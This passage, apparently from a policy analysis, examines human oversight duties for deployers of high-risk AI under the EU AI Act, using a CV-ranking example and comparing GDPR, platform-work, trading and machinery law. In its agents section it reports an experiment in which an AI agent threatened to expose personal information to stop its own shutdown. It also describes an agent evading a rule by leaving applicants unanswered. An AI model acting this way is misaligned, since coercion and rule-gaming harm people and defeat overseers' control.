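This answer is only partly successful. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment let the AI's discrimination through even though they had no manager threatening them and no queue of unemployed people waiting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying difficulty in 1983. An organisation installs an automated system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a recruiter lacks the knowledge to make that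 check, extra time does not supply it.

Better conditions might not be enough. Suppose the employer gives Anna more time, and she now catches 60% of the tool's errors instead of 30%. If she still wrongly reverses 4% of its correct results, the final results contain 580 errors, 80 more than the tool makes alone. She needs to get better at telling correct results from wrong ones, not just more willing to intervene.

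Training might help with that. Green is sceptical, but the EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less blindly afterwards. An employer could show Anna real CVs that the tool had misjudged, though the employer would probably need the provider's help to find them.

Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the EDPS uses, list four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The first two depend largely on how the provider designs the system. The employer controls the third and strongly influences the fourth through the targets it sets and how it treats staff who disagree with the system's output. A duty on deployers can therefore remedy what went wrong in Australia and much of what went wrong in Poland, but it cannot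 make an opaque ranking intelligible.

### Testing overseers or planning for their failure

Walter proposes testing whether oversight works in a particular case. The simplest test compares the results under human oversight with the results the AI would have produced alone. For Anna, that means comparing 730 errors with 500. Walter wants the conformity assessment to require such tests for every high-risk use, and wants the tests to examine whether feedback helps. If oversight does not prevent harm, makes it worse or introduces new bias, the law should limit or prohibit it.

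A weakness of the test is that the provider of a hiring tool would run it itself, before the sale. The provider could use rested, well-trained recruiters and get Ben's results, while an employer that allows one afternoon for 400 applications might get Anna's. The provider's test can show that oversight is possible, and it could expose a design that no recruiter can oversee. But only a test at the employer's workplace could show that oversight works there, which is an argument for giving deployers some duty of their own.

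Prohibiting bad oversight is also harder than it sounds. The European Parliament's 2023 text went a little way towards this. It required that overseers be able to intervene in a system or stop it, except where this would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, but the final Act dropped that exception. Even with the exception, removing Anna would leave a tool that makes 500 errors, and her failure does not prove that 500 is acceptable. Green's approach deals with this better because an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm, and evidence that nobody could oversee it properly would count against adopting it.

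An overseer may also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. The In-Mind article mentions transparency and the chance to contest a decision. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons or point out a mistake in the file. This helps only if the recruiter can explain the result and has the authority to change it. Even so, a poor record of catching errors is not by itself enough reason to remove people from the process.

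Laux assumes that tests will probably never make overseers fully reliable. His proposal borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and terms of office exist because officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux calls this approach "institutionalised distrust" and, as the EDPS summarises it, derives six principles for AI. Organisations should justify their use of a system in detail, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, and keep each supervisory body's powers narrow. Affected people should be able to go to court, and organisations should publish how oversight works and how it performed in tests.

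Laux designed the principles mainly for public bodies, and some would be excessive for a small employer. Collective decisions are the easiest to apply to hiring, but the results depend heavily on the rule for reaching them. Suppose two recruiters with Anna's abilities review every application without seeing each other's decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the employer reverses the tool's decision only when both recruiters disagree with it, they correct 45 errors and add about 15, leaving about 470. If either recruiter can reverse it alone, they correct 255 but add about 745, leaving about 990. Adding the second recruiter therefore makes harmful oversight slightly useful under the first rule, but much more harmful under the second.

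In practice, the two recruiters' mistakes would be related, because both would see the same ranking and probably share some assumptions about good candidates. This would reduce the benefit of the first rule. An employer could lessen the problem by hiding the ranking until each recruiter had made an initial judgement, an approach the EDPS describes for radiology.

Publishing test results would depart further from current law. Article 26 does not require an employer to find out whether the person it assigns to oversee the CV-ranking tool makes the tool's decisions better or worse.

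## Whether deployers know enough and control enough

To test whether its recruiter improves the CV-ranking tool's decisions, an employer needs a set of applications with known right answers. Employers usually don't have one. The provider may have one from its own tests, but it would need the employer's recruiter to take part, so usually neither can run the test alone.

Much of human oversight depends on both the manufacturer and the deployer. The law can fairly hold a deployer responsible only for what the deployer can influence, and a duty does little good if the deployer knows too little to carry it out well. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on the companies that build, adapt and use general-purpose models, uses similar criteria: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

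### Who controls what

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, who worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describe five stages in a modern recruitment tool. The software first extracts information from the CV and the job description, then converts it into numbers it can compare. Next, it scores how well each applicant matches the job and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

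The provider controls nearly everything in the first three stages. If the software misreads a date while extracting information, the error passes into the score, and the recruiter sees only a low number. The employer supplies the job description, may be able to choose how long the shortlist is, and has most influence over the final decision.

| Matter | What the provider decides | What the employer decides |
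|---|---|---|
| Model | Which CVs it learns from and how it scores applicants | Whether to buy the tool, and for which vacancies |
| Screen | Whether the score appears before or after the CV | How recruiters use the screen, within the limits of the manual |
| Shortlist cut-off | Which settings the tool offers | Which setting to use |
| Logs | What the tool records | Whether anyone reads the records |
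| Review | What the manual requires | Who reviews, for how long, and whether they may overrule the tool |
| Stopping | How to halt the tool safely | When to halt it, and how to hire without it |

The employer can handle staffing without anyone's help, so Edwards's warning that deployers may have no access to the model doesn't apply to a recruiter's workload.

The cut-off is harder, because choosing it well requires information from both parties. Suppose the provider tested the tool with a cut-off of 80 points, which puts 40 of the 400 applicants on the shortlist. The employer lowers it to 70 so that fewer people are rejected unread, and the shortlist grows to 100. A recruiter with four hours then has 2.4 minutes for each CV instead of six, and the error rates in the manual no longer apply. Only the employer knows whether the recruiter has time for the longer list, but it needs the provider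 to calculate the error rates at 70 points from its test data.

Deployers also depend on providers for adequate logs. If a recruitment tool records each score but not whether the recruiter opened the CV, the employer cannot later tell whether the recruiter thought about the score before agreeing with it or accepted it automatically. The employer can ask for more detailed logs, but the provider has to build them into the tool.

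Even the decision to stop the tool, which clearly belongs to the employer, gives it real control only if it has kept another way of hiring. An employer that has moved its screening staff to other work may have 400 applicants waiting and nobody to read their CVs.

### What information reaches the deployer

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius tabulated what the 2021 draft required providers to tell the public and users, and what providers had only to keep in their technical files. Users would have learned the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that made it risky, its performance on different groups and the oversight measures. Only the technical file would have covered the test logs and reports, the origin and labelling of the training data, the main design choices and the risk management system. Providers would have had to show that file to authorities and assessors, but not to customers.

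The manual for the CV-ranking tool might therefore state that the tool is right about 95% of applications and less reliable for people who have changed careers. That would help a recruiter decide which files to read more closely. The technical file could also show how the provider defined "right". If the provider compared the tool's results with past recruiters' choices, the figure means only that the tool agrees with those recruiters 95% of the time. It would be weak evidence of whether the applicants could do the job, and the tool could have copied the recruiters' prejudices.

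The table shows what the draft required, not what providers deliver. Not every deployer would benefit from receiving the whole file. A school or small company would probably learn more from a page of known errors, with examples, than from thousands of lines of test logs.

Sometimes the provider does not have the information either. Punzi and colleagues studied a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model at several stages. The system's provider must show that it complies with the Act, but may be unable to get the necessary technical details from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues argue that this gap also weakens the deployer's oversight. They based this on an analysis of the law and the technology, not a survey of employers, and they deliberately chose the most difficult case.

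Older tools for screening CVs are easier to inspect than language models. Some compare the words in a CV with those in the job description, so a recruiter can see that an applicant scored badly because a keyword was missing. But such a tool may not recognise that "ran a team of twelve" is evidence of leadership. An employer that switches to a language model may get better rankings but lose the ability to explain them.

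Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Article 25(4) gives the deployer no right to the information.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of organising this exchange. Every supplier could report directly to the provider of the high-risk system, or each company could collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Schnurr prefers the second, because a provider cannot make agreements with suppliers it does not know about. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk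 system.

Passing information through existing contracts is practical, but a detail that matters to a recruiter may get lost at any point in the chain. The limit on the duty would also suit large suppliers. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are the author's own.

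Information that reaches a deployer may not help the person doing the work. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care. When the unit is full, a coordinator uses the predictions to help decide who can move to another ward. The Act regulates the company that develops the system and the hospital that uses it, but contains little about what the coordinator needs to know.

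Hummel and colleagues, two of whom work for the company developing the system, want its designers to build explanations around what its users need to know. A coordinator might need to know whether a prediction accounts for an infection doctors found that morning. The hospital is better placed than the developer to notice this need, but the developer has to change what the screen shows. Better explanations would not guarantee better decisions, as the experiment with clinicians choosing antidepressants showed.

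Deployers also know things that providers do not. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes an imaginary hospital that uses AI systems from different companies. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has changed the alarm system, but it may now work less well because its developer tested it with the old estimates. Each provider can correctly report that its own product works. The hospital, which connected the two, is in the best position to check them together.

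Some deployers do not know which AI systems they use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* (Sharma) draws on a consultant's assessments of about a dozen organisations. It reports that staff typically name three or four systems before the human resources team mentions a screening tool that it is trying out. Many organisations also assumed that the vendor's documents covered their own duties. This is weak evidence from someone who sells such assessments, but deployers can solve the problem it describes themselves. An employer can find out whether its recruiters use an AI model, even if it cannot find out how the model was trained.

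### How much care each side should take

When two parties can each reduce a risk, economists who study accidents compare the possible arrangements by adding the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) to the cost of preventing it. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CV-ranking tool causes an expected 60 units of harm a year if nobody takes care. The provider can take care by testing the tool and correcting its faults, and the employer by giving recruiters time and checking low-ranked applications. Taking care costs each party 10 units.

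| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Provider only | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Employer only | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both, with an informed employer | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Both, with an uninformed employer | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If the employer knows where the tool tends to fail, both the employer and the provider should take care, because the total then falls to 32. If only one of them can act, the provider is the better choice, but the total is then 13 units higher than when they share the work.

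The result changes if the employer does not know what to look for. Its recruiters may carefully check the top ten applicants while the tool's errors are further down the list. Their work then lowers the harm only from 35 to 30, a gain of 5 for a cost of 10. The total is 50, and it would be better to leave the task to the provider. The provider's care and the cost of the employer's care are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the employer knows.

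More generally, once the provider has taken care, the employer's care is worth paying for only if it brings the harm below 25. In this example, information that costs less than 13 to produce and share is also worth paying for, because it allows the total to fall from 45 to 32. But the provider would bear that cost while most of the benefit would go to applicants, so the provider may not supply the information unless customers insist or the law requires it. Poland's 2021 proposal to make suppliers disclose more about a system's limits would have addressed this problem.

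A legal duty usually has to cover both informed and uninformed employers. With these numbers, requiring all of them to take care reduces the average total if more than about 28% are informed. The required share is higher if uninformed care does damage, as it did with Anna, the invented recruiter who added more errors than she corrected. If an uninformed employer's checks raised the harm from 35 to 38, more than half of employers would have to be informed for a general duty to reduce the average total.

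A direct duty could, however, lead employers to get some of the information they need to comply with it. An employer that must take care has a reason to ask about a tool's failures before buying it, and a provider that refuses to answer may lose the sale. This is more likely to work for a large bank than for a small company that has to accept the provider's standard contract. For small deployers, lawmakers would do better to also require providers to disclose these failures.

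The model also has only one kind of employer care, but in practice some kinds require less information than others. A recruiter who can disagree with the tool without being penalised can act on an obvious mistake while knowing nothing about the training data, but designing a good sample of low-ranked applications requires knowledge of the tool's weaknesses. The case for requiring employers to give recruiters time and authority is therefore stronger than the case for requiring employers to find hidden faults.

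### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer that takes more control of a system may also take on the provider's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, this can happen when a deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

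A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A deployer that moves an already high-risk system to a different purpose can therefore become its provider.

Schnurr applies these rules to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. All the examples in the following table come from that case, except the first and last.

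| What the employer does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Sells or uses the tool under its own brand | Yes, though a contract may divide the obligations differently |
| Uses it to choose staff for promotion, with attendance and performance data | Probably |
| Adds a feature that judges applicants' videos | Probably |
| Uses it for every job the company advertises | Unclear |
| Retrains it each year on recent applications | Unclear |
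| Changes the scoring weights or lowers the cut-off in the tool's own settings | Unclear |
| Has recruiters read twenty more low-ranked CVs | No, because the system stays the same |

The uncertainty about the cut-off could discourage oversight. Lowering the cut-off is one of the most obvious ways for a cautious employer to let a person read more applications. But if that might make the employer a provider, which would have to carry out a conformity assessment, its lawyers may advise against it.

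An employer can safely adjust a cut-off within the range that the original provider tested and planned for customers to use. If the provider assessed only one setting, the same adjustment may shift the provider's obligations to the employer. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. The instructions must list the changes the provider planned, so an employer can check them before buying, but the detailed description is in the technical file.

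Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines to keep routine updates outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. That would help employers as well as the technology companies that supported the series. Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks and that the guidelines should consider. But the guidelines should make clear that adding a reviewer or allowing more time does not make an employer the provider, or they will discourage the oversight that the Act is meant to encourage.

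A deployer that becomes the provider gains new rights to information. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, that duty has expressly included supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing, where these are relevant to compliance.

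An ordinary deployer has no equivalent right to test the system, though its instructions for use cover some of the same known limitations. But an employer that adds video analysis to the CV-ranking tool may have a stronger claim to test the original model than one that uses the tool unchanged and wants to check whether its recruiters can catch the tool's errors. Lawmakers evidently thought that a company needs documentation, information about failure modes and test access to take responsibility for a system. A deployer with a full oversight duty would need at least some of these.

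### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little supervision, often using software tools such as email or a search engine. Suppose the employer replaces its CV-ranking tool with a recruiting agent that reads applications, looks up applicants' published work, emails them questions, books interviews and sends rejections.

Checking every action would take longer than doing the work without the agent. If the agent takes 50 steps for each of 400 applications, it takes 20,000 steps. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each step would need more than 55 hours, while reading all the CVs properly takes only 20. Checking only the final list would miss errors made along the way. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, about 5% of the applications, or 20, will contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, but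 the recruiter can't tell which ones from the final list.

The provider cannot foresee everything either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two rounds of an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. In the first round, the agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. In the second, with newer models and better oversight tools, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

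Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The comparison between the two offices is still useful because both used the same system. A provider's successful test in its own building did not show how the agent would behave among another organisation's staff, who were free to talk it into bad deals.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, the tools it can reach and its permissions. They conclude that a model's developer cannot finish managing these risks before the sale, though it is better placed to deal with some, such as the model revealing sensitive training data. CERRE (2025) similarly argues that agents shift much of the risk to choices made in deployment.

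These arguments support a duty on deployers, because the employer often chooses the agent's permissions and can use them to limit the damage without predicting what the agent will do. If the agent cannot send email, for example, it cannot send a wrongful rejection, whatever its reasoning. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company threatened to reveal personal information unless its managers cancelled a plan to shut it down. It had found both the plan and the information in company emails. Few deployers would have predicted the threat, but they could have prevented it by denying the agent access to those emails.

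*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general method. Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes down its goals, the limits on its actions and when it must hand a case to a human. While the agent works within these rules, people still intervene, but mainly in the cases the rules identified in advance. Afterwards, the person responsible inspects the records and improves the rules for the next round.

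An employer using the recruiting agent might prohibit it from rejecting anyone without a recruiter's approval, require it to hand over any application with a long career break, and have someone read a random sample of its emails every week. This would take far less time than checking 20,000 steps, but the overseer would have to write rules for software. A recruiter who is good at judging CVs may have no experience of that, so the employer would need different training or different people.

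Baum and colleagues say the method can fail at four steps: specifying the rules, translating them into a form the agent can use, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting the results. Suppose the employer prohibits rejections without approval, and the agent leaves weak applicants unanswered instead, which obeys the rule but leaves them no better off. The employer's rule was incomplete, and the employer should correct it. If the agent sent rejections despite a clear prohibition, the fault would more probably lie with the provider's design. The provider would also have to supply records that let the employer tell the two cases apart.

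The paper also argues that whoever sets the rules should answer morally for what the agent does, even without fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for an employer that gave an agent more access than it needed. It is less convincing where the harm came from a weakness in the model that the employer could not have discovered. A moral duty to answer for a result also does not by itself justify a fine.

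Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a ranking tool. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. An employer can restore a deleted file, but it may be unable to reverse a rejection because the candidate has already accepted another job. The employer therefore needs to identify the actions that cannot be undone before the agent starts, and to require approval for them.

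In their view, the Act requires too little of deployers, who are closest to what agents do, and does not even make them implement the provider's oversight measures. The last claim is overstated, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions. But a provider that cannot foresee how its customers will use an agent will find it difficult to write good instructions.

The number of suppliers makes this worse. A recruiting agent may combine models from several companies and use an outside search engine whose operator does not know that the engine is helping to select job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of such tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so their role is mostly left to contracts. Schnurr doubts that a provider could identify every supplier of an agent that analyses job applications. If the search engine starts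 returning outdated information about applicants, the employer may be the first to notice odd decisions but will struggle to find the cause.

Article 25 also fits agents badly, because it assumes that somebody decides to give a system a high-risk purpose. An employer that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chatbot has clearly done so and becomes the provider. It is less clear what happens if recruiters use the company's general assistant to summarise CVs and gradually rely more on its comparisons of candidates. Schnurr adds the case of an agent that begins a high-risk task on its own while pursuing a broader goal.

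The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would settle part of this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers agents and connected systems that coordinate a series of actions for a high-risk purpose.

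If the exclusion is effective, an employer that still used the agent to select applicants could become its provider and owe all of a provider's duties. The original provider would not have to share documentation, known failures or test access if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that suppliers' separate duty to reach a written agreement has no such exception, but that it is unclear whether this would help the employer. If it did not, the employer would have to assess an agent whose model it cannot inspect and whose suppliers it may not know. The employer would be wiser not to use that agent for hiring.

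## What EU laws that already bind users show

EU law already holds employers, banks and trading firms responsible for software and machines they use, including many built by other companies. Under the rules on data protection, platform work, algorithmic trading and workplace machinery, an organisation cannot defend itself simply by proving that it followed the manufacturer's manual. These rules impose different duties, and some have a much longer track record than others.

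### Data protection: decisions that nobody really made

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The duty to respect this right falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the CV-ranking tool, that is normally the employer, not the software company.

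Article 22 still allows an organisation to automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore does not require anyone to watch the tool as it runs. The employer must either have people make the decisions or, if it relies on a contract or consent, provide a person when an applicant asks for one.

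Organisations once seemed able to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a bank had refused her a loan. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because the bank had refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

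OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) takes the judgment to mean that a decision can still count as automated if the human involved had no real influence on the outcome. An employer that "rubber stamps" an algorithm's suggestions for promotion may therefore be breaking the law.

The recruiter who opens only the ten highest-ranked of 400 CVs is in a similar position, because the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 390 applicants. The employer could argue that automatic rejection was necessary for a contract, but the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines illustrate this exception with a business that receives tens of thousands of applications. An employer that could read all 400 CVs in 20 hours would struggle to make that argument.

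In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. This would give the employer a much stronger defence, although applicants could still ask for human intervention.

The SCHUFA judgment also shows that data protection law can bind more than the user. It made the company that produced the score responsible, because that company had the information. The reasoning does not apply directly to the CV-ranking tool, because SCHUFA was a controller that calculated scores from its own data, whereas a software company usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. But the Court clearly wanted to avoid a situation in which neither company was responsible because each had only part of the information.

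### Fines have mostly hit companies that run their own software

Data protection authorities can fine a company that breaches Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OnLabor lists several cases about work. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each, because their systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity for riders to challenge the results. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

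In August 2026, Dutch regulators imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Together with the Amsterdam ruling, the fine is good evidence that courts and regulators can judge whether a nominal human reviewer really reviewed a decision.

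It is weaker evidence of how the law would work against an ordinary employer. Uber, Foodinho and Deliveroo manage thousands of people through their own systems, so they could hardly claim that they did not understand the software or could not change it. Their drivers and riders also knew that something had happened, because they lost work or income. An applicant whom the CV-ranking tool places 200th cannot tell this from the rejection, which is the same as the one sent to someone whose CV a recruiter has read.

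Article 22 also leaves open how good the human involvement must be. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in an organisation's governance. The EDPS published a report on human oversight in 2025, but it is not legally binding (Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, calls for robust procedures and control mechanisms wherever an organisation uses automated decision-making systems. An employer does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

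The GDPR does not make a separate oversight duty redundant. Its rule on solely automated decisions covers an employer that relies only on an AI tool's ranking of applicants. But if a recruiter spends 20 seconds on each CV and sometimes disagrees with the tool, an authority would have difficulty calling the decision "solely" automated, however poor the oversight.

### Platform work: enough staff, and protection for them

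About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) regulates the companies that run these apps, and its Article 10 contains the kind of oversight duty that critics of the AI Act wanted.

A platform must have enough people to oversee its automated systems effectively. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, it must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ceasing to use it. Only a human may decide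 to suspend or close a worker's account.

Article 11 also gives individual workers the right to ask for an explanation of a decision and for a person to review it. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

The words "competence, training and authority" also appear in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but the Act has no counterpart to the Platform Work Directive's rules on staff numbers, reprisals and evaluation. If the Directive applied to the employer with the CV-ranking tool, then regardless of the tool's manual, one recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 applications would plainly not be enough, and the employer could not punish that recruiter for disagreeing with the ranking.

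It is easier to show that such rules are needed than that they work. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, but by then they had lost access to the app and whatever they would have earned through it. Requiring a human to make the decision before an account is closed would address that loss, provided the human does more than approve the algorithm's choice.

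### Most governments missed the deadline

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so on time, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About half of the rest were debating legislation, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

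The delay matters to workers because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A rider in Berlin who loses an account cannot yet rely on the directive's oversight rules against a private platform, although the GDPR and German labour law still apply. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Court of Justice can fine states that fail to do so. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late in implementing a whistleblower directive, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

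Germany must also decide who should owe the duties. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour. When a subcontractor employs the riders but a platform's algorithm directs their work, the employer may know no more about the algorithm than a shop knows about its CV-ranking tool. The directive places the oversight duty on the platform, which at least controls the software.

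Article 10 therefore has almost no enforcement record. Lawmakers have shown they can agree on a detailed duty for users, but nobody yet knows whether platforms will hire enough overseers, or whether doing so will help workers.

### Algorithmic trading: responsible for bought software too

Financial firms have lived with an oversight duty since January 2018. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to control, test and monitor their systems. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the details:

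- While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time. The trader in charge does this, and so does a risk control function that does not answer to that trader.
- Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.
- Automatic controls must block or cancel orders whose price or size is outside set limits.
- In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.
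- The firm needs enough staff with the right technical knowledge, and its risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders.
- Every year it must assess and validate its systems and its own controls, and senior management must approve the report.

Trading firms often write their own algorithms, but Article 4 of the regulation also covers firms that buy or outsource their software, which are in a similar position to an employer that rents a tool. Such a firm remains "fully responsible" for its obligations and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them, so it cannot tell the regulator that only the vendor understands the product.

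National financial regulators enforce the rules, and they have more power over a trading firm than an AI authority will have over an employer. Most firms need the regulator's permission to trade, and the regulator can ask for details of their algorithms and controls. In 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates these regulators, reviewed the framework and concluded that it had broadly met its objectives. The authority was assessing its own field, so its conclusion deserves some caution, but it had several years of practice to consider.

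An accident in London shows how the different controls work. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered one worth $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

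British regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million in 2024. The UK had left the EU but kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without scrolling down to read all the alerts, and the bank's real-time monitoring had been too slow to escalate the problem.

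The automatic block stopped most of the order, while the on-screen warning had no effect. This supports the safety engineers' preference for guards over instructions. A person still had to cancel the rest of the order, and the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had received by the time the trader did so. The regulators' findings don't indicate that the algorithm malfunctioned. The regulators fined the bank for failures in its own controls, which no supplier of an algorithm could have managed for it.

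### Workplace machinery: two sets of duties for one machine

EU machinery law requires the manufacturer of a metal press to design it to be safe, supply instructions and affix the CE marking. Directive 2009/104/EC also requires an employer that buys the press to make sure that it is suitable for the work and that people can use it safely, taking account of the conditions and hazards in that workplace.

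The employer's duties continue for as long as it uses the press. If safety depends on how the press is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use. If wear could make it dangerous, the employer must have it inspected periodically, and also after an accident, a modification or a long period out of use. The employer must keep records of the inspections, maintain the press, give workers information they can understand and train them properly.

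Neither the manufacturer nor the employer can hand its responsibility to the other. A manufacturer may not leave off a guard because the employer promises to train its workers. If nobody can hear a machine's alarm above the other machines in the factory, the employer has to deal with that, even if the manual says the alarm is loud enough. To do this, the employer has to know its own building, its staff and what the manufacturer has told it about the machine, but it doesn't need to know metallurgy.

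The directive also covers the factory robots that the 2026 amendments removed from Article 26 of the AI Act. A factory must therefore still train the people who work with these robots, inspect the robots where the directive requires it, and keep them safe. These duties protect the factory's workers but would not help a person outside the workplace, such as a job applicant.

National labour inspectorates enforce the directive, and each member state sets its own penalties. In its 2021 strategy on health and safety at work, the Commission reported that fatal accidents at work in the EU had fallen by about 70% between 1994 and 2018, although such accidents still killed more than 3,300 people in 2018. The EU's first directive on work equipment took effect at the end of 1992, shortly before that period.

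The directive does not account for the whole decline. The figures cover every kind of fatal accident at work, including falls and vehicle accidents, and the Commission acknowledged that deindustrialisation and better medical care had contributed. The figures also do not separate the effect of the employer's duties from that of safer machines. But millions of businesses, including very small ones, have operated under parallel duties on manufacturers and employers for over thirty years, which makes it hard to argue that such duties are unworkable.

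### What transfers to AI, and what does not

A small employer is more like a factory than a trading firm or a platform, because it uses a product that somebody else designed. In other ways, the comparison with machinery is the least helpful of the three.

| System | Who usually builds it | Who suffers when it fails | When the failure becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | Often the trading firm | The firm, and then the market | Within seconds or minutes |
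| Platform's algorithm | The platform | The worker | When work, pay or access disappears |
| Metal press | An outside manufacturer | The employer's own workers | Usually at once |
| CV-ranking tool | An outside provider | Applicants | Rarely, because nobody learns how they would have performed |

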